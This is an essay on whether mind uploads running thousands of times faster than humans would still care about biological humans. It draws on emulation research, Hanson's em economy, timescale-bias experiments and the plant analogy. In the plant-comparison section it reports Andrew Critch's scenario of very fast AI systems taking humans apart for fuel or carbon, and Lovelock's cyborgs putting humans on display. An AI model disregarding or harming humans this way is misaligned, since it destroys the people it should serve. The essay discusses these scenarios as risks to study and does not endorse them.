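# Whether uploaded minds running thousands of times faster would care about biological humans

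## Uploads, speed-up and the question of moral regard

Mind uploading means copying a human mind from a brain into a computer, which nobody has done. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of everything in the scan that matters to thought, and run the model. A good enough model would have the person's memories and behave as the person would have. Such a working copy is usually called an "upload" or an "emulation", which the economist Robin Hanson (2016) shortens to "em" in *The Age of Em*.

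A program can run faster than the thing it models, so an upload might think a thousand or more times faster than a biological brain. To such a mind, biological humans would seem almost motionless. There are no uploads to observe, so all the evidence about whether a sped-up upload would still care about biological humans comes from analogies with ordinary humans, and some of these analogies apply to uploads much better than others.

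### What an upload would be

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a model. In gradual uploading, microscopic devices attach to neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them until no living neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would need a way to record the activity of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) throughout a living brain without harming it, and no such technology is in prospect. It is still the most relevant case here because the original person survives. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. If DigiDave ran a thousand times faster, the nearly motionless people around him would include BioDave, the man he remembers being last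 week.

An upload has to be an emulation of a person's mind, not just a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Human psychology is a guide to uploads only because they are emulations. A mind that works by the same causes as a human one should start out with human habits of attention and sympathy, including the bad ones.

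Whether an upload would be conscious is an open question. Some theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, largely because of gradual uploading, in which devices replace neurons one at a time. If each device does exactly what its neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished upload were not conscious, consciousness must have either vanished with a single replacement or faded while the person kept insisting that nothing was different, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe. The dispute matters less for predicting how an upload would treat people, since a copy with the same organisation would behave the same way on either view. It matters more for whether an upload has "subjective time", meaning time as the mind experiences it, since an upload that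 isn't conscious would experience nothing.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. The largest complete wiring map of a brain, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September. The map took a decade-long partnership and covers about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The biggest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and by the time Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, human checkers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. AI is making that checking much cheaper. But a wiring map alone does not show how strongly one neuron drives another, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the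 neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Some claims about uploading go beyond what has been achieved. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 highly simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds the program converted the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "go forward" or "groom", which ready-made controllers in the body model carried out. A short script of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

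A newer Stanford effort aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, and there are doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model fitted to such recordings could predict a brain's activity well and still be a simulation in the sense above.

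Estimates of when a human emulation might arrive are rough. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) acknowledge that it may take decades or never happen, but add that AI could speed up the research. Hanson guessed that it would happen within about a century.

### Why an upload could run fast

People expect uploaded minds to run faster than brains for two reasons. First, electronic parts are much quicker than neurons. Human neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest and perhaps 10 or 20 times a second when busy, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Second, signals travel much faster in cables than in nerve fibres, at a large fraction of the speed of light rather than about a hundred metres a second at best.

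An owner can make an emulation run faster by buying more hardware. Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that this is possible because many parts of a brain work at the same time, so the emulation can be spread over more processors. He expects the price to rise roughly in proportion to the speed, up to about a million times human speed.

So far, all human-scale brain models have run slower than real time. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) modelled the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. They used 68 billion simplified neurons and all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, then Japan's flagship supercomputer. The model ran 578 times slower than real time, so one second of brain activity took almost ten minutes to compute. Lu and colleagues later ran a model of the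 whole brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, and it was between 65 and 119 times slower than real time.

Smaller models have run in real time. Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, simulated a million neurons at that speed on four graphics processors, and *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* mentions a cat-sized cerebellum model of more than a billion neurons that did the same on 1,280 processors. The slowness of the human-scale models therefore reflects their size relative to the hardware, not a natural speed limit at k = 1.

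Buying more processors does not necessarily make an upload run faster. Engineers distinguish weak scaling, where a bigger machine runs a bigger model in the same time, from strong scaling, where a bigger machine runs the same model in less time. A fast upload needs strong scaling, but Yamaura and colleagues tested weak scaling because their goal was a larger model. Strong scaling is harder to achieve because the processors must keep exchanging signals, and beyond some point they spend more time waiting for messages than calculating. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles for mammal-sized models, and both improve slowly. Every two years, peak processing power has roughly tripled, while the capacity of the links has grown by a factor of only 1.4.

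Going from 65 times slower than real time to 1,000 times faster requires a 65,000-fold gain in speed. At those rates, with a machine of the same size, processing power would improve that much in about twenty years and the links in about sixty-five. This extrapolation is crude and assumes neurons far simpler than a faithful copy is likely to need. Better methods could shorten the wait, especially programs that calculate only when a neuron fires instead of updating every neuron at every instant. Zanichelli and colleagues think such methods might allow a very large cluster to simulate even a human brain in real time in the not too distant future. Real time is only k = 1, though, and nobody has demonstrated a thousandfold speed-up for anything like a human brain.

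### What a thousandfold speed-up means

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of subjective seconds that an upload lives through per second of calendar time, the time that clocks and biological humans keep. The conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = k × calendar time

| What happens in the biological world | At k = 1,000 | At k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One second passes | 16.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
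| Someone speaks one word (0.4 seconds) | 6.7 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| One hour passes | 41.7 days | 1.1 years |
| One day passes | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| One year passes | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Someone walks, at 1.4 metres a second | 1.4 mm per subjective second | 0.14 mm per subjective second |

To an upload running at a speed-up of k = 1,000, a friend who sleeps for eight hours seems to be away for eleven months, and a single human step seems to take about eight minutes. At k = 10,000, a person walking seems to move about as fast as the tip of a clock's minute hand.

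How biological humans would look to a fast upload depends partly on the upload's own body, if it has one. Hanson says that a faster mind can control a proportionally smaller body, so an upload running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body a millimetre or two tall. To an upload that size, a person covering 1.4 millimetres per subjective second would seem to walk at an ordinary pace but would look as big as a mountain. However, Hanson expects most uploads to spend their time in virtual reality, and an upload that watched the biological world through a camera would see people of normal proportions who hardly moved.

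### Hanson's scenario

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Hanson. *The Age of Em* assumes cheap brain emulation and competitive markets with little regulation, then applies textbook economics and other standard science to work out what follows. Hanson is explicit that he is describing the resulting scenario, not recommending it.

Robin Hanson summarized his scenario in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. In his scenario, ems can do any job a human can, and factories can make them as fast as hardware becomes available. Their numbers grow rapidly, and wages fall to barely the cost of keeping an em running. Biological humans all have to retire. Collectively they are rich and quickly get richer, because they own capital in an economy that doubles every month or so. People who own no capital lack this source of wealth, and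 Hanson advises holding assets or insurance against the event. The ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Hanson expects them to leave humans in peace for reasons related to shared institutions. The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed and has a useful career of about a subjective century, then retires to a slower speed. The era may last only a calendar year or two before something else replaces it, and Hanson does not claim to know what.

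At that speed, a century-long career takes about five weeks of calendar time. A typical em experiences the whole era as one to two thousand years of history, while one or two years pass for biological humans.

Status and selection could also affect how ems see slow people. Hanson expects em speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, with faster levels carrying higher status, which amounts to a class system. Biological humans would be a little over three levels below the typical worker. He also expects nearly all ems to be copies of the few hundred or thousand most productive humans, and to be unusually hard-working, conscientious and agreeable. Experiments on ordinary volunteers are therefore a weaker guide to them than to an upload of someone picked at random.

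Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which would leave ems with most of the work. AI progress since 2016 has made that assumption very hard to believe. This weakens his picture of an economy run by ems, but how a sped-up human would regard slow ones does not depend on who does the work.

### A thousand or ten million?

Hanson bases his figure of 1,000 on the economy's doubling time. He told The Jim Rutt Show that an em running at that speed fits about a subjective century, a whole working life, into the month that the economy takes to double. A different doubling time would change the typical speed.

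Much larger figures, up to ten million, also circulate. The ten-million figure comes from dividing a processor's clock rate, about two billion ticks a second, by the firing rate of a fast neuron, about 200 times a second. This is a poor estimate of how fast a mind could run. Yamaura and colleagues used a supercomputer with two-gigahertz processors, for which the division gives a ten-million-fold speed-up. Their simulated cerebellum ran 578 times slower than real time, so the estimate was too high by a factor of nearly six billion.

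The reason is that a processor does far less in one tick than a neuron does in one firing. The cerebellum model updated its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At k = 1,000, a computer would have 100 nanoseconds per update, or 200 ticks, which is tight but conceivable. At k = 10,000,000, it would have a fiftieth of a tick, during which light travels three millimetres. No machine that simulates a brain step by step on processors like these could run that fast. Even a factor of a million, the top of the range over which Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed, would leave only a fifth of a tick, so his estimate depends on hardware designed for the purpose. A speed-up of ten million may not be impossible, but the usual arithmetic doesn't support it.

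The exact speed-up matters less to the question of moral regard than it might seem, because ordinary conversation already breaks down at a thousand times human speed. At ten million times, a spoken word would last 46 days to an upload.

### Moral regard, and two questions about it

Moral regard for someone here means recognizing that they have a mind, caring what happens to them, and giving their interests weight in decisions. These usually go together, but one can be missing when the others are present. A torturer knows that the victim has a mind but doesn't care about their welfare. A newspaper reader can be upset by an earthquake abroad and then do nothing differently. A pensions official may feel nothing for the pensioners and still make sure that each gets the right amount.

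The distinction matters because speed might damage one part of moral regard and spare the rest. An upload remembers being a biological human, so it is unlikely to come to believe that biological humans are mindless, but it might lose its vivid sense of their minds when each step they take seems to last eight minutes. It could also keep that sense and stop caring about them, as people do with friends who have drifted away. Biological humans who live off their property, as in Hanson's scenario, may not need affection from uploads as long as uploads still take their interests into account when making decisions. Laws or habits can sometimes ensure that when feeling does not.

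Whether fast minds would discount slow people is a separate question from whether they would be right to. The first question is psychological, and experiments on how people perceive slow or distant things bear on it, but the second is ethical and no experiment can settle it. Uploads might neglect biological humans out of a bias they would be ashamed of if they noticed it. They might also have a sound argument for giving slow people less weight, but be too fond of them to act on it.

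Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests that matter in their own right. They had machines in mind, and nearly all writing on the ethics of uploading is about what humans might do to uploads. But it is fairly clear that uploads would have to apply the same standard to biological humans, who meet it at any value of k because being slower doesn't weaken the evidence that they have interests. It is still open to argument how much those interests should count against the interests of minds that live through a thousand years in each of ours.

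The psychological and ethical questions affect each other in one way. Uploads running this fast would have plenty of time to read philosophy. If there is a good argument for giving slower people less moral weight, some uploads would find it and act on it, whatever they felt. They might be persuaded just as easily by a bad argument that happened to suit them.

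## How speed of movement affects whether we see a mind

People see minds most readily in things that move at about human speed. This tendency, which psychologists call "timescale bias", is the most direct evidence about how biological humans might look to a fast upload. Things that move much more slowly than their observer may seem to have less of a mind, but there is little evidence that the effect is strong enough to make an upload running at a thousand times human speed stop seeing people as people. Observers seem to like slow-moving people less, without doubting that they are conscious or can feel pain.

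### Four experiments on speed and mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in the 1990s that moving at a human tempo might make a thing look as if it has a mind. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) tested the idea in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*. They expected people to attribute the most mind to things moving near human speed, and less to things moving faster or slower.

In the first study, 240 students and pedestrians each rated ten or eleven targets from a list of 22, including rocks, vines, sloths, dogs, hummingbirds and humans. They marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast the target moved and another to show how much it seemed to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 for speed and 108 for mind. Rocks averaged 13 and 6, sunflowers 23 and 11, and Venus flytraps 40 and 32. Among the animals, perceived mind tended to rise with speed and then fall. An upside-down U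 accounted for 37% of the variation in perceived mind, compared with 6% for a straight line.

A survey like this can't show that speed is the cause. People may think dogs have more of a mind than turtles or houseflies because dogs behave more cleverly. The researchers found that brain weight did not explain the ratings, but brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence, since a cow's brain is much heavier than a dog's.

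In an experiment designed to isolate the effect of speed, 63 students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and stop-motion toys. Each student saw three films in slow motion, three at a medium speed that matched the rhythm of a person walking, and three sped up. The slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times the medium speed and the fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed. Figures at the medium speed scored highest and the fastest figures scored lowest. However, the slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones only 3, so students had much less time to notice a mind in the fast figures.

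In the experiment closest to the case of uploads, 49 students watched films of people walking down a city street at about 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres a second. The middle speed is typical for a city of that size. The students rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed, and how much the walker appeared to have a mind. Walkers at the typical pace scored highest, and this time the slowest scored lowest. The upside-down U also appeared in ratings of only the first film each student saw, so the students were not just comparing one walker with the next.

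Finally, 94 students watched a 35-second cartoon of a purple blob that oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people in the background moved at the blob's pace, at a third of that pace, or 3.3 times faster. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people matched its speed. This matters for uploads because it suggests that people judge speed relative to whoever else is around, rather than against a fixed range of speeds that look mindful. But the effect was weak. It explained about 4% of the variation in ratings and was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

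### Why human speed might be the standard

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people read minds when doing so is useful. Guessing at the intentions of something far faster than you is of little use, because you can neither catch nor escape it, and a fixed rule such as running away or playing dead works better. The same guesswork is unnecessary with something far slower, because you can easily outmanoeuvre it whatever it intends. The researchers add that people learn by copying actions they could perform themselves, and that people generally credit those who resemble them with richer minds. These explanations came after the fact, and none of the four experiments varied how useful it was to read the target's mind.

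If the explanation is right, a fast upload would have very little use for reading human minds from moment to moment. When someone takes half a second to reach for a switch, an upload at k = 1,000 has more than eight minutes' notice. But speed doesn't help an upload outmanoeuvre the people who own its building, supply its electricity or vote on its legal status. To foresee what those people will do next month, it has to think about what they believe and want.

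*Attributing Mind to Others* (Zhuzha, 2011) describes an experiment that gives this some support. People who could earn money by predicting a robot's behaviour saw more of a mind in it than people who had no reason to predict it. The functional explanation implies that uploads would keep seeing minds in humans for as long as human decisions mattered to them, but might stop once those decisions no longer did.

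### Less mind, or less liked?

The pedestrian experiment had students rate walkers almost entirely on positive traits. Students who rated a slow walker as less smart and less competent may have seen less of a mind, or may just have mildly disliked the person. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Timescale Halo*, using films from the original experiment. (Preston worked on both papers.) Scheming and deceit also require a mind, so if slow walkers seem to have less mind, they should seem less capable of both. Observers who simply dislike slow walkers should instead rate them lower on good traits and higher on bad ones.

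Dislike of slow and fast walkers fitted the results better. Ninety-six students rated walkers on sixteen traits from 1 to 7. Walkers at an average pace scored highest on the good traits (4.59, compared with 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones) and lowest on the bad traits (3.92, compared with 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones). The researchers call this a "timescale halo", after the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone improves opinions of their unrelated qualities.

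Ratings of single traits are more informative than these averages. The first five rows below come from a pilot study in which 51 students rated how capable the walker was of each thing. The remaining rows come from the main study.

| Trait (1 to 7) | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Feels pain | 5.06 | 4.86 | 4.82 |
| Feels pleasure | 4.04 | 4.94 | 4.41 |
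| Planning | 4.12 | 4.98 | 4.59 |
| Warmth | 3.78 | 4.73 | 4.20 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Helpful | 3.84 | 4.76 | 3.76 |
| Lonely | 5.31 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| Nervous | 4.91 | 3.84 | 4.17 |

Slow walkers seemed almost exactly as conscious as anyone else and, if anything, slightly more able to feel pain. They also seemed much lonelier and more nervous, and loneliness requires an inner life. Their low score for pleasure is harder to reconcile with this. I think slow walkers may have looked unhappy, and students may have rated how they seemed to feel instead of what they were able to feel.

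Dislike, too, explains only part of the effect. Students' general feeling about a walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good traits. Hernandez and colleagues used only human targets, so their result doesn't show whether people see less mind in slow robots and blobs.

Being disliked and seeming mindless are separate dangers for biological humans. How much uploads would share people's dislike of unusual speeds depends on its cause. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that unusual speeds look strange and that people prefer others who resemble them. Slow humans would soon stop looking strange to an upload, because all of them are slow and the upload knows why, but they would still be very unlike it.

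### Attempts to repeat the effect

Zhuzha's own experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, found no timescale bias. Zhuzha analysed the ratings of 64 students who watched someone walk down an empty street at 1.09, 1.29 or 1.59 metres a second, all within the normal human range. Average ratings of the walker's mind were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. Zhuzha had also secretly timed the students' walking, and it made no difference whether the walker's pace matched theirs.

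The thesis tested only about twenty students per speed, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The empty street may also matter. In the original films, a slow walker stood out because other pedestrians were walking past, but Zhuzha's walkers had nobody to be compared with. This fits the blob experiment, in which the effect depended on the background people.

A later experiment partly confirmed the bias against seeing minds in fast-moving things. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) showed people cartoons of two stick figures at either 10 or 26 frames a second and asked them to describe what happened. The researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the figures. When the figures drifted at random, the score fell from 1.48 at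 the slower speed to 0.54 at the faster one. When they did something with a simple goal, such as chasing or fighting, it fell only from 2.40 to 2.14. When one figure seemed to be tricking or coaxing the other, speed made no clear difference.

Obviously social behaviour can apparently lead us to see a mind even when the movement is unusually fast or slow. Humans often behave this way, but an upload at k = 1,000 would have trouble seeing it live, since a twenty-second joke would last five and a half hours for the upload. It would have to record people and speed up the playback, as in time-lapse films of plants. Morales-Bader and colleagues did not test slow movement, which is the half of the effect that concerns uploads, so the evidence for that half comes mainly from the original experiments and the films that Hernandez and colleagues reused.

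### From perceived mind to moral concern

People tend to feel more moral concern for beings they see as having more of a mind. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God. In some surveys, people judged which of the two was more capable of, for example, feeling hunger or planning. In others, they gave personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm.

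The answers about capacities fell along two dimensions. One, called "experience", includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other, called "agency", covers self-control, memory, planning and thought. Adults scored high on both, while God scored high on agency and low on experience.

Reluctance to harm a character correlated far more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Judgements about who deserved punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). These correlations are based on only thirteen characters, but the differences within each pair are large.

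Most questions in the timescale experiments were about agency (intention, thought, intelligence, competence). The exception was consciousness, which Gray and colleagues place under experience, and students later rated slow and average walkers almost equally conscious. Zhuzha similarly found that students credited walkers they liked with more agency (a correlation of 0.39) but no more experience (−0.03). So if slowness lowered an upload's opinion of biological humans, it would probably make them seem dim before it made them seem unable to suffer. People think of babies in much the same way, and protect them without asking for their views. An upload with this bias might be careful not to hurt humans but see no reason to consult them.

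How we treat a being also affects how much of a mind we see in it. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) reviews several examples. In one experiment, participants who were told to eat beef jerky then saw less of a mind in cows than those told to eat cashews. Because the researchers chose who ate what, the difference can be attributed to the food. In a study of prison staff, executioners dehumanised inmates more than guards and support workers did, though that study can't show whether the job or the attitude came first.

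Harm can also make a victim seem to have more of a mind. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) describes five studies by Ward, Olsen and Wegner. Participants saw more mind in a patient in a vegetative state after reading that a nurse had deliberately cut off the patient's food, and more in a robot after reading that a researcher had stabbed it with a scalpel. In the case of a fully conscious woman, however, participants who read that her boss abused her thought her less able to feel pain than those who read that he treated her normally.

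Biological humans are more like the woman than the robot, at least while uploads remember what humans are. An upload that profited from neglecting humans, for example by taking over land they lived on, would have a motive to think less of their minds, and their slowness would be a convenient excuse. This motive seems a more serious risk than the perceptual bias alone, because it would get stronger as the harm increased.

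### From fourteen times slower to a thousand

The slowest film in the original experiments ran about 14 times slower than the medium version, and the slow pedestrians walked at about half the normal pace. At k = 1,000, a person would appear about 70 times slower than the slowest toy. There is no good way to extend the curve that far, because students could recognise every action in the films even at the slowest speed, but an upload that glanced at a person would see no action.

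Observers might keep attributing less of a mind to people as they slowed down, until the people seemed like statues. The decline might also level off or reverse, because a person who doesn't visibly move looks like a photograph, and we rarely doubt that someone in a photograph has a mind. Researchers could test this by showing ordinary volunteers high-speed footage slowed a thousandfold.

A harder problem is that the observers in these experiments lived at the same speed as the humans they used as a standard. An upload could compare biological humans with the uploads around it, which would make them a thousand times too slow, or with the pace at which it remembers humans moving, measured in calendar time, which would make them normal. Morewedge and colleagues leave open which speed observers treat as normal, though they suspect it depends on the observer's own group and situation.

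In a small check on the blob cartoon, 32 people rated the background humans instead of the blob. Viewers noticed that the humans moved more slowly in one version, but credited them with just as much mind. Those humans had all slowed down together, as all biological humans would from an upload's point of view, so none of them looked odd beside the rest. With about eleven viewers per version, the check could have missed a substantial difference, but it matches the upload's situation better than one slow walker in a normal crowd does.

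Studies of vision suggest that people's sense of a normal pace shifts easily. There is no single natural walking speed. *Adaptation reveals sensory and decision components in the visual estimation of locomotion speed* mentions a report that people in Britain and the Netherlands walk 50% faster on average than people in Brazil and China. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017) had people watch 30 seconds of slow-motion film of pedestrians or runners. Film at normal speed then looked too fast, and the researchers had to slow it down before it looked natural. Speeded-up film had the opposite effect. Each experiment had only five participants, but the shifts were consistent.

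An upload living among other uploads would therefore probably come to see their pace as normal, even if it remembered living at human speed. Watching humans for a while might make them seem slightly less slow. But the shifts in these experiments were modest, and nothing suggests that vision could adapt to a thousandfold difference in speed.

### Whether knowing better would help

An upload would know that biological humans have minds, because it was once human itself. But knowing that someone has a mind evidently doesn't prevent a low opinion of it. The students who rated pedestrians also knew that the pedestrians had minds, yet they rated the slow walkers lower. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out the question about having a mind and kept the ones about intelligence and competence.

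Research on slow-motion video tests more directly whether knowledge can correct a bias about speed, though here slowness makes people look more deliberate, not less. In experiments by Caruso, Burns and Converse, viewers judged a violent act more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, reminding viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. More encouragingly, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger note in *Slow motion bias* that people's overestimates of how long an action took seem to disappear when they know exactly how much the film has been slowed; an upload would always know its own speed-up factor.

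Training may help as well, although the evidence from football is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees chose more severe punishments after watching fouls in slow motion. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials at normal speed and at quarter speed, and found no consistent bias. Slow motion instead sharpened the officials' judgement, making the worst fouls look worse and the moderate ones milder. These officials had years of practice at one narrow task, and a fast upload could get that much practice at watching humans within a few calendar days.

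An upload that did not fully correct for the difference in speed might judge humans too harshly. Someone who blurts out an insult has a fraction of a second to think better of it. To an upload running at k = 1,000, each word would last several minutes, and the insult could look like a considered decision.

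## The comparison between slow humans and plants

People imagining how a very fast mind would see us often compare humans with plants. The comparison sounds ominous because we walk past plants without noticing them and cut them down when they get in the way. It helps show how inert biological humans could look to a fast upload. It is much weaker evidence that the upload would stop caring about them, because plants differ from us in many ways besides speed, and those other differences probably explain most of our indifference to plants.

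### Von Baer's fast and slow people

The thought experiment dates back to at least 1860, when the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer asked in a lecture how nature would look to people with a different inner measure of time. He estimated that we take in six to ten separate impressions a second, and argued that we judge the pace of everything else by that rate. He then imagined people with a pulse a thousand times faster than ours, who live through as much as we do in a thousandth of the time and are frail with age at 29 days. They could easily follow a flying bullet by eye. But someone born at new moon would see the moon grow and then shrink away, and would conclude that all later nights would be dark. These people would doubt old reports of snow as much as von Baer's audience doubted ice ages.

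Von Baer then shortened life by another factor of a thousand, to about 42 minutes. People who lived that briefly would think that grass and trees never changed. They wouldn't see animals move and could only infer it, as we infer that the stars have moved. Only other humans would seem alive to them.

The people who live 29 days run at a speed-up of k = 1,000, and those who live 42 minutes run at k = 1,000,000. Von Baer describes the world as lifeless to the second group, who run a thousand times faster than Hanson's typical em.

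Von Baer also imagined people who lived more slowly. To someone who lived for 80,000 years, a year would feel like less than nine hours, and plants would visibly grow. Von Baer thought this slower view was closer to the truth, because living things never stand still and only seem to when the observer's measure of time is too short. By this reasoning, a fast upload that saw humans as fixed objects would be mistaken. But von Baer was writing about perception, and he drew no conclusion about how fast people should treat slow ones.

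### Opposite predictions from the same picture

Two recent writers have used the plant comparison to predict how minds faster than ours would treat us. Both were writing about AI, not uploads, so neither had in mind a machine that remembers being human.

Andrew Critch, who works on risks from AI, shows people a slow-motion film of passengers on a railway platform and asks them to imagine AI systems that think and act 10 million times faster than we do. To those systems, humans would be nearly stationary objects, like plants or rocks, which they could take apart for fuel or carbon. Critch thinks this could soon leave no humans alive, and he points out that our own civilization shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects. He uses the film because he finds it more persuasive than any single story about how AI might go wrong. The film shows a much smaller difference in speed than the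 one he describes, since its frame rates suggest it slows the passengers only about 26 times.

James Lovelock, the scientist best known for the Gaia theory that the Earth and its life form one self-regulating system, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that new beings would emerge from AI, think 10,000 times faster than we do and regard us as we regard plants. He called them cyborgs, although they would be entirely engineered. In *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview from just before his hundredth birthday, he said that we are faster than plants by about the same factor. He found this reassuring because people like plants. When someone asked him how a cyborg could take an interest in anything so slow, he asked why, in that case, anyone goes to Kew Gardens, the botanical gardens in London.

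Lovelock also thought the cyborgs would need us. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and according to his theory, living things keep the Earth cool enough for life. Cyborgs would want a cool planet too, so they would have to cooperate with the rest of the living world.

This argument gives cyborgs more reason to protect plants than people. Vegetation on land and in the sea cools the Earth by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute at the level of intelligence, but minds 10,000 times faster than ours are unlikely to lack intelligence. Overheating may also be too remote a danger to motivate them. The Sun will take several hundred million years to overheat the Earth, which is trillions of subjective years at k = 10,000, and in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* he accepted that cyborgs might not worry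 about it. According to the review *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, Lovelock also considered in the book that cyborgs might leave the Earth, or might replace photosynthesis with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air.

His point about Kew is better, but it offers less reassurance than it seems to. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book, Lovelock suggests that cyborg scientists may put live humans on display, and says that negotiations between the two species are almost impossible to imagine. The gardeners at Kew keep a plant safe and look after it well for as long as they want it there, but they don't weigh its interests against their own, which is the most important part of moral regard. If uploads came to feel about us as visitors feel about the palms, they would care in a way what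 happened to us, but they wouldn't give our interests that kind of weight.

### The argument in steps

Applied to uploads, the pessimistic version of the comparison goes like this:

1. To a fast enough upload, biological humans would seem to move as slowly as plants seem to us.
2. We give plants little moral regard because they are so slow.
3. Slowness would affect an upload's moral regard in the same way as it affects ours.
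4. So a fast enough upload would give biological humans little moral regard.

Whether humans would look as slow as plants depends on the speed-up and on the plant. Guerra, Betti and colleagues (2024), in *Plant awareness in the hand*, filmed a climbing pea that took about six hours to reach a pole and grip it. A person needs about a second to reach for a cup. To an upload running at k = 10,000, that second would seem to last nearly three hours, so Lovelock's comparison is reasonable for a fairly quick plant. At k = 1,000 the reach would seem to take 17 minutes, and a person walking would seem to move at roughly a snail's pace. An upload at that speed would find humans extremely slow, but it could see within a minute of watching that they were going somewhere.

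The comparison depends mostly on the claim that we disregard plants because they are slow, and that claim is also the hardest to support. Plants have no faces or nervous systems. They don't cry out or run away when someone hurts them, they are mostly the same colour, and there are enormous numbers of them. Any of these facts could explain our indifference even if slowness played no part.

### Why people overlook plants

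In 1999 the botany educators James Wandersee and Elisabeth Schussler gave the name "plant blindness" to people's tendency not to notice plants or appreciate their importance. Some researchers now prefer "plant awareness disparity". Plants are neglected in budgets as well as in classrooms. Environmental History Now's *Plant Blindness and “Seeing” Vegetal Timescales* reports that in 2011 plants made up 57% of the species on the US federal endangered list but received less than 4% of federal spending on endangered species.

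Guerra and colleagues review several experiments on attention and memory. Balas and Momsen showed people a rapid series of pictures and found that they missed fewer targets that came soon after a plant than after an animal. People tend to miss a target that comes soon after a picture that holds their attention, so the plants had probably held it less. Schussler and Olzak asked psychology and botany students to recall pictures of plants and animals, and even the botany students remembered the animals better. Zani and Low found the same when each scene contained both an animal and a plant.

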